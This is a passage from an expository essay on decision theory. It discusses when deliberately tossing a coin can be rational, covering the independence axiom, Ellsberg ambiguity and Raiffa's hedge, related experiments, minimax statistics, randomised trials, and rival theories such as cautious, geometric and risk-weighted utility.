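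Machina's reply has drawbacks. Suppose two travellers with the same tastes each hold a ticket to Paris, one won in a toss and the other received as a present. The dealer offers both a fresh toss for 1. The winner refuses and the other accepts, although the same things can still happen to each of them. What a traveller should do then depends on the history of her ticket, and it isn't clear how much of that history counts. A raffle last year might count as her toss, and so might chance differences in which city had cheap flights when her aunt bought the present. Harsanyi's appeal to the lottery of birth raised the same difficulty.

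The reply also creates a problem for game theorists, who usually predict play by examining the last stage on its own and working backwards. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which Machina's approach conflicts with this method, because what a player does at the last stage may depend on risks from earlier ones.

If the mother instead redescribes her outcomes as Broome suggests, she satisfies consequentialism, at least formally, but she is no longer a counterexample to expected-utility theory.

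The reply also doesn't suit every violation of independence. Bradley and Stefánsson reject it for people who make the Allais choices because they fear regret or risk. Once such a person knows that the 11% event has occurred, she can have a sure million. Taking the million removes any chance of ending up with nothing, whatever risk she faced earlier, so she should take it, and plan to take it from the start. But if she had to commit beforehand, she would prefer the 10% chance of 5 million. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that she should give up reduction, which means she ranks the same final probabilities differently depending on when she chooses.

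### McClennen's reply: keeping to the plan

Edward McClennen's *resolute* chooser can leave her later preferences as they are. She decides before the toss to keep whichever ticket she gets, so when the dealer offers her 11 for her 10, she sticks to her plan and refuses. She pays nothing, whereas the sophisticated traveller pays once and the short-sighted one pays every time. Supporters of geometric rationality, a rival theory that favours some mixtures, likewise ask an agent to choose "updatelessly", following the policy she would have picked at the start.

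The resolute traveller does better than anyone else, which is a real argument for being like her. But when the time comes to refuse the fresh toss, she prefers to accept it. It is the last offer she will ever get, and accepting it will have no further bad effects. The benefit came from expecting to refuse, and she has already had it. Bradley and Stefánsson observe that most decision theorists side with the sophisticated agent here. The resolute traveller also needs to be sure that she will refuse. If she thinks she may weaken when the dealer appears, she has a reason to hire the lawyer.

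Resolution resembles resisting temptation, but Thoma notes that someone who refuses dessert after swearing it off acts against what she now wants to have, while the traveller who refuses the dealer acts only against her present ranking of lotteries. Whether acting against that ranking is a fault depends on what such rankings are for.

### Thoma's reply: what are her ends?

*Instrumental rationality* is the skill of taking good means to one's ends, whatever they are. The arguments about dealers are supposed to show that the traveller lacks this skill. Thoma argues that the case against violating independence fails whether the traveller's ends include lotteries or only final outcomes.

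If lotteries are among her ends, she wants the toss for its own sake. She pays the dealer 1 for another toss, as a child might pay for another ride on a roundabout, and gets what she most wants each time. She ends up with the same lottery as before and less money, but on this view she can no longer have the earlier lottery, and nobody has shown that she should still aim for it.

This defence proves too much, as Thoma recognises. If any attitude to lotteries may be an end, almost no principle of choice under uncertainty survives. Even *state-wise dominance* fails. On this principle, an option is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good however things turn out, and better if its result is also better in some cases. But a person who loves certainty could prefer a guaranteed bad result to a gamble that is sure to give a better one. Someone tossing a coin to decide which of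 two friends gets some candy could refuse to add a free extra piece if one particular friend wins, because it would make their prospects unequal. Neither could be criticised for failing to serve her own ends.

Suppose instead that only outcomes are ends. Then paying the lawyer is a real failure, since the traveller gets less than she could have had however the coin lands. But Thoma argues that she can avoid it without adopting independence. If the Cookie Monster wants only cookies, it may keep 40 or risk them on a fair coin toss for 100, and neither choice clearly serves its end better. It is then rationally free to choose either, so it can't also be required to follow whichever ranking of gambles it happens to have. Similarly, an agent may rationally choose against her ranking of gambles when that saves her from a sure loss, as McClennen's resolute chooser does.

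That freedom is a problem for anyone who thinks of preferences as guides to action, because the agent may now set her ranking aside whenever following it would be expensive. It also doesn't help a traveller who prefers a coin toss between Paris and London to either city. Thoma still accepts state-wise dominance when only outcomes count. If Paris and London are final outcomes and the traveller ranks them equal, the toss gives her something as good as Paris whether it lands heads or tails, so she has to rank it equal to Paris even before any dealer arrives. The defence is available only when A and B are themselves gambles, like the two worth £10 in Green's example.

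## Does a coin toss help when the probabilities are unknown?

So far the traveller has known the odds of every lottery she faced. Suppose instead that a bag contains red and black balls, and all she knows is that the chance of drawing red lies between 0.3 and 0.7. She can bet on either colour. A winning bet gives her 100 units of utility and a losing one gives her nothing. If the chance of red is q, betting on red is worth 100q and betting on black is worth 100(1-q). If she tosses a fair coin to choose her colour, the toss is worth

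½(100q) + ½(100(1-q)) = 50,

whatever q is.

| Chance of red | Bet on red | Bet on black | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Lowest value | 30 | 30 | 50 |

An expected-utility maximiser settles on one value of q, and for any value the toss is worth the average of the two bets. Being unsure about q doesn't change this. If she thinks 0.3 and 0.7 are equally likely, her overall chance of red is 0.5, and both bets and the toss are worth 50.

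The toss is strictly best only for someone who ranks options by the bottom row, which shows *worst-case expected utility*, the lowest expected utility an option has under any of the probabilities she considers possible. Loseto and Lucia's players used the same rule, but were unsure about their own utilities instead of the odds. The rule is less cautious than judging an option by its worst outcome, which is zero for both bets and for the toss.

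The toss helps because the two bets do worst in opposite cases, red when q is 0.3 and black when q is 0.7. Investors call this *hedging*. Only a fair coin gives the full benefit. A coin that picks red three times in four gives a worst case of 40. The toss doesn't help if both bets do worst in the same case. For example, a fair toss between a bet of 100 on red and a bet of 90 on red has a worst case of 28.5, halfway between their worst cases of 30 and 27.

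The traveller's preference for the toss violates independence, and the replacement argument shows where. The fair toss, M, is worth 50, and so is a preliminary coin flip that leads to M either way. Replacing the first M with a bet on red gives her a ¾ chance of betting on red and a ¼ chance of betting on black, which is worth 40. Independence requires the value to fall again when the other M is replaced with a bet on black, which is worth only 30. But the value rises back to 50, because the black bet offsets the red bet already there.

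### From Raiffa's objection to an axiom

Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which many people seem to think this way in his 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on the first urn. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits these choices, because preferring the first urn for a bet on red implies that red has a chance below ½ in the second, and preferring it for a bet on black implies the same about black. Economists call unknown odds *ambiguity* and a dislike of them *ambiguity aversion*.

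Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that a coin toss makes the preference pointless. Anyone who tosses a coin to choose which colour to bet on in the second urn has an even chance of winning whichever ball comes out, the same chance the first urn offers.

Moscati (2024), in *Ellsberg 1961*, describes how Raiffa applied the coin to another of Ellsberg's examples. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Raiffa combined the four bets into two packages:

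| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Package A | Bet on red | Bet on black or yellow |
| Package B | Bet on black | Bet on red or yellow |

Someone with the common preferences prefers package A whether the coin lands heads or tails. Yet whatever colour of ball is drawn, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give an even chance of the prize. Ellsberg answered that the packages either changed his problem or failed to show that A must be better. Raiffa had tended to make the common choices when Ellsberg tested him, but felt guilty about it. Savage also made these choices, which violate his own axioms, and stood by them.

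Raiffa meant his coin toss as an objection to ambiguity aversion, but economists later used it to define that attitude. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) give an axiom that if two bets are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. They credit the axiom to earlier work by Schmeidler. Mixing two bets here means mixing what they would pay for each colour of ball. The axiom requires only a weak preference for hedging, so expected-utility maximisers also satisfy it, because they are indifferent between the mixture and either bet.

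In their 1989 article, Gilboa and Schmeidler combine this axiom with a limited form of independence, under which mixing two bets with the same sure thing never reverses their ranking. Independence is limited to sure things because mixing in another bet, unlike a sure thing, can offset a bet's risks. They prove that, given completeness, transitivity, continuity and a condition that better results make a better bet, a person satisfies both axioms if and only if she maximises worst-case expected utility over some set of probabilities. The set need not include every probability her evidence allows. If the traveller takes seriously only chances between 0.4 and 0.6, each bet is worth 40 to her and she gains less from the coin.

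Such a person maximises expected utility when she knows the odds, so she prefers to randomise only among bets whose odds she doesn't know.

### Before or after the draw

The hedge depends on how she thinks about the toss. There are four possible results:

| | The ball is red | The ball is black |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, so she bets on red | 100 | 0 |
| Tails, so she bets on black | 0 | 100 |

Raiffa read the table by columns. Whichever ball is drawn, the coin gives the bettor an even chance of winning 100, so the toss is worth 50. But she could also read the table by rows. She then holds a bet with unknown odds however the coin lands, and since that bet is worth 30 in the worst case, so is the toss. It seems natural to read by columns if the coin lands after the draw and by rows if it lands before.

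An expected-utility maximiser gets 50 whichever order they average in, because they assign a single probability to red. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, point out that the standard framework puts the draw first. They regard this as harmless for expected utility but say it rules out plausible patterns of ambiguity aversion.

The order in which she learns the results also matters. Suppose someone has drawn the ball but keeps it hidden, and the coin lands heads. The traveller now has a bet on red, worth 30 to her, and she wants to toss again, as she did with her tickets to Paris and London.

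She may even wish that she had chosen one of the options outright. In one version of Zollman's air-travel example, the chance of a delay is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. Suppose the fast flight is worth 1 without a delay and 0 with one. The slow flight is worth 0.8 with a delay but only 0.2 without one, because she will regret her caution. The worst-case expected utility is 0.30 for the fast flight, 0.32 for the slow one and 0.46 for a fair toss. If a friend tosses the coin and books the fast flight, she ends up with the option she ranked last.

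Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, treats both readings of the table as legitimate and measures how far a person accepts Raiffa's. The measure is a number δ between 0 and 1, which represents her belief that randomising removes the uncertainty. In the example, the toss is worth

50δ + 30(1-δ) = 30 + 20δ.

The coin is useless to her if δ is 0, and as good as known odds if δ is 1.

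She may toss the coin in her head, where nobody can observe it, so Saito infers δ from how much she values having more options. If an experimenter fixes her colour, she can't randomise, and her bet is worth 30. If she may choose the colour, she can, and the bet is worth 30 + 20δ. A bet with known even odds is worth 20(1-δ) more than that. The distinction between a fixed and a chosen colour also answers part of Raiffa's objection, because Ellsberg had fixed the colour in advance in the relevant comparisons. Saito adds that Raiffa assumed people can commit to the coin's result. Someone who slightly prefers red may bet on red even if the toss comes out for black.

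*Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) models an agent who thinks that nature settles part of the uncertainty before she moves and the rest afterwards. Suppose the bag is already one of two types, with a chance of red between 0.3 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 0.7, and the exact chance within that range is fixed only after her toss. If the bag is the first type, a bet on red is worth at least 30 and a bet on black at least 50, so a toss between them is worth 40. If it is the second type, the two values swap and the toss is still worth 40. Each bet alone is worth only 30, because the bag may be the type that is worse for that bet. The toss therefore protects her against uncertainty about the bag's type, but not against the uncertainty settled after the toss.

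Tossing a coin before the draw can even do harm. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, consider someone who can bet either that today's temperature reaches 20°C in Athens or that it does in Beijing, and who knows little about either city. If she bets on Athens, only the weather in Athens matters to her. If she first tosses a coin to choose the city, the weather in both matters, and her bet is still ambiguous.

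In their model she can narrow the range of probabilities she considers through mental effort. Suppose each bet pays 100 and the chance of winning seems to lie between 0.3 and 0.7, but she can narrow the range for one city to between 0.4 and 0.6 with effort equivalent to losing 5. A bet on either Athens or Beijing is then worth 100 × 0.4 - 5 = 35. A coin toss between the two bets is worth 30, whether she thinks about neither city, one or both. She has to do her thinking before she knows which city she will bet on, just as the traveller had to pack before a coin toss settled her destination. In the same model, she can like a toss that comes after the draw.

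### Experiments with Raiffa's coin

In *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) tested whether the order matters to people. Their subjects could bet on a bag with one red and one blue chip to win €10, or on a bag with two chips of unknown colours to win €10.20. When subjects chose a colour and then made a single choice between the bags, about half took the known bag, giving up €0.20 of the prize to avoid the unknown odds.

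Other subjects chose a bag for a bet on red and a bag for a bet on blue, and a die determined which bet would count. The die works like Raiffa's coin, since anyone who picks the unknown bag both times has an even chance of winning. Only 25% to 29% of these subjects chose the known bag both times. That drop alone doesn't prove that they saw the hedge, because people who choose carelessly are also less likely to pick the known bag in both bets than in a single bet. But the result was much the same whether the die was rolled before the choices or after someone had drawn the chips, even though people who read the table by rows should have avoided the unknown bag more often when the die was rolled first.

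In a follow-up, the experimenters filled the unknown bag only after the die roll. According to Baillon and colleagues, Saito's and Ke and Zhang's arguments imply that the die should then have had no effect, but it still did. People who hedge this way seem to care little about the order of events.

In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) let subjects bet on white in an urn with 49 white and 51 red balls, or on green or yellow in an urn with unknown proportions of the two. Some subjects were also explicitly offered the option of choosing between green and yellow by a fair coin toss after the draw. This option wins with probability 50% whatever the unknown urn contains, compared with 49% for white. The experimenters carried out the result of the toss, so subjects could not back out.

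Some subjects also watched a video before choosing. One video explained the coin by columns, noting that it wins half the time whether the ball is green or yellow. Another explained it by rows, noting that the chance of winning is still unknown after the coin lands heads or tails.

| | White, when there was no coin | White, when there was a coin | The coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 45% | 37% | 26% |
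| Video explaining columns | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Video explaining rows | not tested | 41% | 41% |
| Both videos | 58% | 23% | 55% |

Without a video, more people chose white than chose the better coin, so many had probably not worked out what the coin did. After both videos, white was much more popular among people who had no coin than among those who did. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, although each group had only 44 to 60 people and Kuzmics and colleagues had not planned that comparison. They estimate that up to 35% of subjects dislike unknown odds and would value a coin that somebody else made binding. At least 23% made choices that no standard theory of ambiguity aversion can explain.

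Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, found that many people let a coin decide even when it offers no hedge. Their subjects made 21 choices between an urn with known odds and an urn with unknown odds, for a prize of €15. The known chance of winning fell from 100% to zero in steps of five percentage points. Each time, subjects could instead tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device would choose for them.

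Under both expected utility and worst-case expected utility, nobody should tick this box more than once. If the unknown urn is worth the same to someone as a known 40% chance, a toss between it and a known 50% chance is worth 45%, so she should take the 50%. The known urn is equally good whatever the unknown urn contains, so it can't make up for the unknown urn's bad cases. Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 people who made plainly inferior choices at the ends of the list. Of the 35 people whose answers they analysed, 23% never ticked the box, 29% ticked it once and 48% ticked it at least twice.

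When a guaranteed €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, only about 10% of participants ticked the box more than once, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Cettolin and Riedl at first concluded that people couldn't compare the two urns and let the coin toss decide for them, in which case they don't rank the toss above both urns.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, ran a further experiment to separate that explanation from a preference for randomisation. Among people who had shown the pattern, about half fitted incomplete preferences, about a third a preference for randomisation, and the rest both. The device was popular with about half of all participants, but only about one in six clearly preferred the mixture itself.

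### Minimax rules in statistics

Statisticians faced the same problem before Ellsberg. In 1950 Abraham Wald proposed that a statistician with no probabilities for the possible states of the world should use a *minimax* rule, which minimises her largest expected loss. As Gilboa and Schmeidler note, this rule is equivalent to maximising worst-case expected utility, so their axioms provide a justification for it.

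Suppose a pharmacist has to decide whether a batch of pills is genuine. A genuine batch always passes her test, and a fake one passes 40% of the time. A wrong verdict costs her 1. She should reject any batch that fails, but when a batch passes she has a choice:

| What she does with a batch that passes | Expected loss if it is genuine | Expected loss if it is fake | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
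| Accepts it | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rejects it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accepts it with probability 5/7 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The minimax rule is to randomise, which lowers her largest expected loss from 0.40 to 2/7, or about 0.29. A *Bayesian*, who assigns probabilities to the states of the world and maximises expected utility, never needs to randomise. Suppose she thinks, before the test, that the batch is genuine with probability g. Accepting it after a pass then has an expected loss of 0.4(1-g), rejecting it has an expected loss of g, and randomising gives an average of the two. She should accept if g is above 2/7 and reject if it is below. At exactly 2/7, all three rules have the same expected loss.

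The minimax rule resembles the guard's schedule, but it treats nature as the attacker. Unlike the guard, the pharmacist has no opponent studying her. If fakes are rare, she will throw away two in seven good batches to protect herself against them.

A Bayesian with g = 2/7 could nevertheless follow her rule. Kuzmics and colleagues cite a more general 2017 result by Kuzmics, based on a theorem of Wald's. If someone can randomise and commit to the outcome, and her choices fit a standard theory of ambiguity aversion, they also fit expected utility with some probabilities. The traveller with a binding coin, for example, chooses as if she thought red and black were equally likely. Raiffa's coin therefore makes a dislike of unknown odds hard to detect, but it doesn't show that the dislike is irrational.

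### Why randomise a trial?

Medical researchers often assign patients to treatments at random, and many regard such trials as the best evidence available. A Bayesian seems to have no reason to randomise. As Zollman points out, she should randomise only among ways of dividing the patients that she considers equally informative.

Ties are rare when patients differ in something a doctor can measure precisely. Suppose four patients are aged 30, 41, 52 and 65, and two of them will get a new drug. Pairing the youngest with the oldest makes the average ages of the two groups differ by one year. The other two ways of forming pairs give differences of 12 and 23 years. If age affects recovery, a researcher who divides the patients at random has a two-thirds chance of running a worse trial than if she had paired the youngest with the oldest.

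She may reply that she can't balance the groups on a trait she hasn't measured. If half of 100 patients have a hidden trait that affects recovery, randomly dividing them into two equal groups puts between 20 and 30 of those 50 in each group about 97% of the time. With four patients, two of whom have the trait, both land in the same group a third of the time. Random division of a large group has a clear advantage for a researcher who fears the worst case, because any fixed list might put all the patients with the trait in one group, and she would judge the list by that possibility.

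A Bayesian doesn't need this protection if she considers all such separations equally likely, since a fixed list is then as likely to be balanced as a random one. But this holds only if the way she makes the list doesn't affect what kind of patients end up in each group. A doctor who assigns patients by judgement may unknowingly send the healthier ones to the treatment she believes in. *Randomization in Experimental Design* argues that the Bayesian case against randomising rests on a faulty analysis going back at least to Wald, and that random allocation prevents such differences from influencing which patients get which treatment. In terms of the fixed-outcomes condition, a random list isn't a mixture of the lists the doctor would have written.

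The other main defence of randomising is that a trial usually has to convince someone besides the researcher. *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) addresses the apparent conclusion that randomising has no value for a statistician who uses personal probabilities. *In Defense of Randomization* cites Kadane and Seidenfeld's point that some experiments are meant to prove a hypothesis to others, and Savage's remark that the need to randomise may arise because an investigation concerns more than one person.

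Suppose a drug company chooses which patients get its drug, and they recover faster. A sceptical reader can't tell whether the drug worked or whether the company used what it knew about the patients to pick those who would recover anyway. If the company used a lottery that she can check, she can rule out the second explanation. Both can be ordinary Bayesians, and the company strictly prefers the lottery if it needs to persuade her. Like the guest who tossed a coin in front of his host, the company benefits because somebody else can see how it chose. *Optimal Bayesian Randomization* (Berry and Kadane, 1997) gives a formal model in which randomising is strictly optimal for a Bayesian, mainly because several parties make different decisions and observe different data.

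A random draw can still put most of the older patients in one group. A sceptical reader would then have good reason to doubt the comparison, and the researcher would wish she could draw again. She can avoid this by ruling out badly unbalanced divisions beforehand and drawing only from the rest. With the four patients above, she would pair the youngest with the oldest and toss a coin to decide which pair gets the drug.

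## Which rival theories allow it, and why?

The traveller tossed a coin to choose between the red and black balls because she didn't know the odds. Under some theories, she can have a reason to toss one even when she knows every probability. These theories assume reduction but not independence, so the value of a mixture need not be an average of the values of its components.

### Caution about one's own tastes

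Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, describe a person who isn't sure how much money matters to her, and so has several utility functions in mind. For each function v she works out a lottery's *certainty equivalent* c(L, v), the sure sum that has the same utility as the lottery. She then values the lottery at the lowest of these sums:

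V(L) = the lowest c(L, v) over all her utility functions v.

In one example, a person thinks an even chance of $10,000 or nothing could be worth anything from $3,500 to $4,500 to her. When asked what she would pay for it, she says at most $3,500.

Suppose she has two utility functions, u and v. On u, each pound up to £60 adds 1 unit of utility and each pound after that adds ½. On v, each of the first ten pounds adds 3 units and each later pound adds 1. She can have P, an even chance of £20 or £100, or Q, a ⅞ chance of £60 and otherwise nothing. On u, the prizes in P have utilities of 20 and 80, which average 50, so P is worth a sure £50. The other figures are calculated the same way.

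| | Worth on u | Worth on v | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | £50 | £60 | £50 |
| Q | £52.50 | £50 | £50 |
| Fair toss between P and Q | £51.25 | £55 | £51.25 |
| P with probability ⅕, otherwise Q | £52 | £52 | £52 |

P does badly on u, where the last £40 of the big prize counts for half, and Q does badly on v, where not ending up with nothing matters most. Mixing them raises the lower figure, as it did for Loseto and Lucia's players. *Cautious stochastic choice, optimal stopping and deliberate randomization* (Henderson, Hobson and Zeng, 2022) shows that some mixture beats both lotteries if u and v rank them in opposite orders and a single sum, such as £51 here, lies between their two worths on each function.

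They apply the theory to the owner of an asset who has to decide when to sell. An expected-utility maximiser can do no better than fix an upper and a lower price in advance and sell when the market reaches either. In one of their examples, a cautious owner who follows the theory values no such plan more than selling at once, but she does prefer a plan that draws the upper price at random, provided she sticks to the price she draws.

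Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use certainty equivalents instead of expected utilities so that caution lowers the value of lotteries but not of sure things, since a sure £50 is worth £50 under every utility function. This lets them explain the *certainty effect*, a tendency to favour whatever is guaranteed. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that most of their subjects preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice only divides the chances of winning in the first by four, so by independence people should choose the same way in both. With two suitable utility functions, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues value the 80% chance at 2,904, less than the sure 3,000, but the 20% chance at 535 and the 25% chance at 530, so the preference reverses.

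One rival theory replaces independence with the assumption that if a lottery is at least as good as a sure sum, it stays at least as good when both are mixed with the same third lottery. A sure sum can therefore lose some of its appeal inside a mixture but can't gain any, so a mixture of two equally good lotteries is never worse than they are. Suppose P and Q are each as good as a sure £50. Replacing P with £50 inside a mixture of the two can't improve it, and neither can then replacing Q with £50. This leaves £50 for certain, so the original mixture was worth at least £50.

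However, the theory gives no reason to toss a coin between a lottery and a sure sum. On the function that gives the lottery its lowest worth, the mixture's worth lies between those of the lottery and the sure sum, so the mixture can't rank above both.

Someone who mixes for these reasons behaves differently from someone whose tastes change from day to day. If she is also offered a sure £51.90, she still chooses P a fifth of the time while Q is available, because that mixture of P and Q is worth £52 to her. If Q is withdrawn, P is no use to her on its own, so she always takes the sure sum. Removing one option has made her less likely to choose another, which can't happen if she merely picks one of her utility functions at random each time and follows it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, prove that anyone with continuous preferences who strictly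 prefers some mixture must sometimes become less likely to choose one option when another is removed. They also prove that a cautious agent with finitely many utility functions strictly prefers some mixture if and only if she shows the certainty effect.

Being unsure of her own tastes doesn't by itself give her a reason to toss a coin. She could take a weighted average of u and v, which is itself a utility function, and so be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. The preference for mixing comes from using the lowest figure, which the 2015 paper defends as a rule for people who can't compare two options: "when in doubt, go with certainty". Her choices fit the paper's theory exactly if she is sure of a ranking only when all her functions agree on it, and takes a sure sum whenever she is unsure how it compares with a gamble. This is an odd justification for tossing coins, because the rule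 only tells her to prefer sure things.

### Counting probabilities twice

Chew, Epstein and Segal (1991), in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility*, propose a formula in which probabilities appear in pairs:

V(L) = the sum of pᵢpⱼφ(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j.

We can picture the agent drawing from the lottery twice and using φ to score each possible pair of results. If φ(x, y) is the average of u(x) and u(y), the formula reduces to expected utility.

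Another special case is the product of two expected utilities. Suppose the traveller multiplies a city's score for food by its score for theatre. Paris scores 3 for food and 1 for theatre, and London scores 1 for food and 3 for theatre, so each city is worth 3. A fair coin toss between them has an expected score of 2 for food and 2 for theatre, so it is worth 4.

The toss scores higher because, half the time, one of the two imaginary draws gives Paris and the other gives London. The product formula scores that pair at 5, compared with 3 for two draws of the same city. But the traveller will make only one trip, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument from mutual exclusiveness was aimed at this kind of reasoning.

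A different φ makes her dislike mixtures. Suppose she squares the expected score for food and adds the expected score for theatre, and London's theatre score is now 9. Paris is then worth 3² + 1 = 10 and London 1² + 9 = 10, but the toss is worth only 2² + 5 = 9. Both formulas can also describe people who are averse to risk, if the lotteries are over money and each extra pound adds less to both scores than the one before. Chew and colleagues wanted a theory that allows risk aversion with either attitude to mixing, because they regard attitudes to risk and to mixing as separate, and because the existence of equilibria in games depends on attitudes to mixing.

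Their main axiom concerns two equally good lotteries. For every mixture that gives one of them less than half the probability, some mixture that gives it more than half must be equally good. Given their other assumptions, this means that a 70–30 mixture is as good as a 30–70 one. Epstein and Segal later applied this condition to the kidney. To support the axiom, Chew and colleagues imagine drawing a ball from an urn to decide which of the two lotteries someone will face. She may care whether there is a draw, because it adds uncertainty, without caring which colour leads to which lottery. This makes the axiom plausible for someone who already rejects independence, but it isn't a reason to reject independence.

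With three possible outcomes, an agent who satisfies the axiom can like mixtures among the better lotteries, dislike them among the worse ones, and be neutral in between. Chew and colleagues use this to answer Green's argument about the outsider who profits from each new toss. If the agent likes mixtures because she enjoys gambling, a losing streak may eventually end that enjoyment, and her losses are then a limited price for her fun. The answer works only if she stops liking mixtures in some region, and the traveller with the product formula never does. It also fits awkwardly with reduction, because an agent who cares only about final probabilities doesn't enjoy the tossing itself. In *Deliberately Stochastic*, randomising is explicitly valuable only for the lottery it produces.

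### A bargain between values

*Geometric rationality* also uses products. The agent has several utility functions, each running from 0 to 1, with weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1. She ranks lotteries by the geometric average of their expected utilities:

G(L) = EU₁(L)^w₁ × EU₂(L)^w₂ × …

With two equally weighted functions, this is the square root of the product of their expected utilities, so it ranks options the same way as that product.

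Zollman describes an academic choosing between two flights. The longer one guarantees that he will arrive in time for his talk, and the shorter one lets him spend the morning with his family. If only family counts, the shorter flight is worth 1 and the longer one 0. If only his career counts, the values are reversed. Each flight therefore has a geometric average of √(1 × 0) = 0, while a fair coin toss between them has one of √(½ × ½) = ½. Zollman judges each option by its lowest value under any weighting of family and career, which also gives 0 for each flight and ½ for the coin toss.

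A geometric average is zero if any value's expected utility is zero, however high the others are. A mixture can avoid this by giving every value some expected utility before the coin lands. A mixture also never ranks below both of its components, because the logarithm of the geometric average G is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the expected utilities, and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms.

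Defenders of the theory reject independence openly, and they explain why with a story about a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if those were the only options, they would go to Boston. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets it and to Atlanta if he doesn't. Utilities of 0.4 for Alice and 1 for Bob in California, with those below for the other cities, fit the story:

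| | Alice | Bob | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.346 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.447 |
| 80% California, 20% Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.608 |
| 80% California, 20% Boston | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.600 |

The chance of California is the same in the last two rows, so by independence it should make no difference to the choice between Atlanta and Boston. The couple think it should, because Bob already does very well in the likely case and so Alice should have her way in the unlikely one. With these numbers they still wouldn't toss a coin between Atlanta and Boston, because the toss would score only 0.418. The story is therefore an argument against independence in general, but a case for tossing coins needs values that conflict more sharply, like the academic's.

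If Bob doesn't get the job, a dealer might offer to switch the couple from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. They would refuse, because they still take into account that they might have moved to California. They are choosing updatelessly. Even if they had never discussed the two cities beforehand, they would work out what they would have agreed to and do it.

*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends such refusals more generally and compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians eventually dropped without contradiction. It treats the number of rival theories that relax independence as evidence that the axiom is too strong. But that number gives little support for preferring a mixture to both of its components, because the theories disagree about mixtures. Some allow a mixture to be better than both components, others allow it to be worse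 than both, and those that keep betweenness rule out both possibilities.

A more specific objection is that a fair bargain between two people may not be a good model for one person's choice. Alice and Bob have separate lives, so if Alice gives way, she bears the loss. The academic's family life and career are both his, and he can decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Defenders of geometric rationality reply that they chose a couple only because it makes the wish for fairness easier to see, and that one person can reasonably seek the same fairness between different kinds of preference. This reply assumes that a preference can have a claim to fair treatment, as a spouse does.

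The formula's ranking also depends on where each utility function has its zero, whereas the choice of zero makes no difference in expected-utility theory. Suppose missing the talk or the morning at home is only a slight loss, so that each value scores 0.9 at worst instead of 0. Each flight then scores 0.949 and the coin 0.95, so tossing the coin brings almost no gain. In John Nash's theory of bargaining, which also multiplies utilities, the zero is what each person gets if they fail to agree. The academic isn't bargaining with anyone, so his zero has to be set some other way.

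### A taste for long shots

In the philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* (2013), the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by her chance of getting at least that much. If the outcomes have utilities u₁ to uₙ, from worst to best, then

V(L) = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ - u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ - uₙ₋₁),

where Pₖ is the probability of doing at least as well as outcome k. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and if r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. Economists know this way of valuing lotteries as *rank-dependent utility*, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982, and they mostly use it to describe what people do. Buchak defends it as a theory of rational choice. On her view, people may decide for themselves how much a chance of doing better should count, just as they decide how good each outcome is.

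Zollman gives a case with r(p) = √p, so that small chances count for a lot. One state of the world has probability 0.1 and the other 0.9. Act A1 pays -10 in the unlikely state and 2 in the likely one, while A2 pays 10 in the unlikely state and -2 in the likely one. Moving up from -10 to -2, then to 2 and then to 10 adds 8, 4 and 8, so the value of each option is

-10 + 8√(chance of at least -2) + 4√(chance of at least 2) + 8√(chance of 10).

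| | At least -2 | At least 2 | 10 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.38 |
| A2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.79 |
| A1 with probability 0.517, otherwise A2 | 0.948 | 0.514 | 0.048 | 2.42 |

The mixture in the last row is the best available. Its chances are averages of the chances in the two rows above, but the square root of an average is larger than the average of the square roots. For example, a 4.8% chance of 10 adds about 1.76 to the mixture's value, compared with only 0.39 in expected-utility theory.

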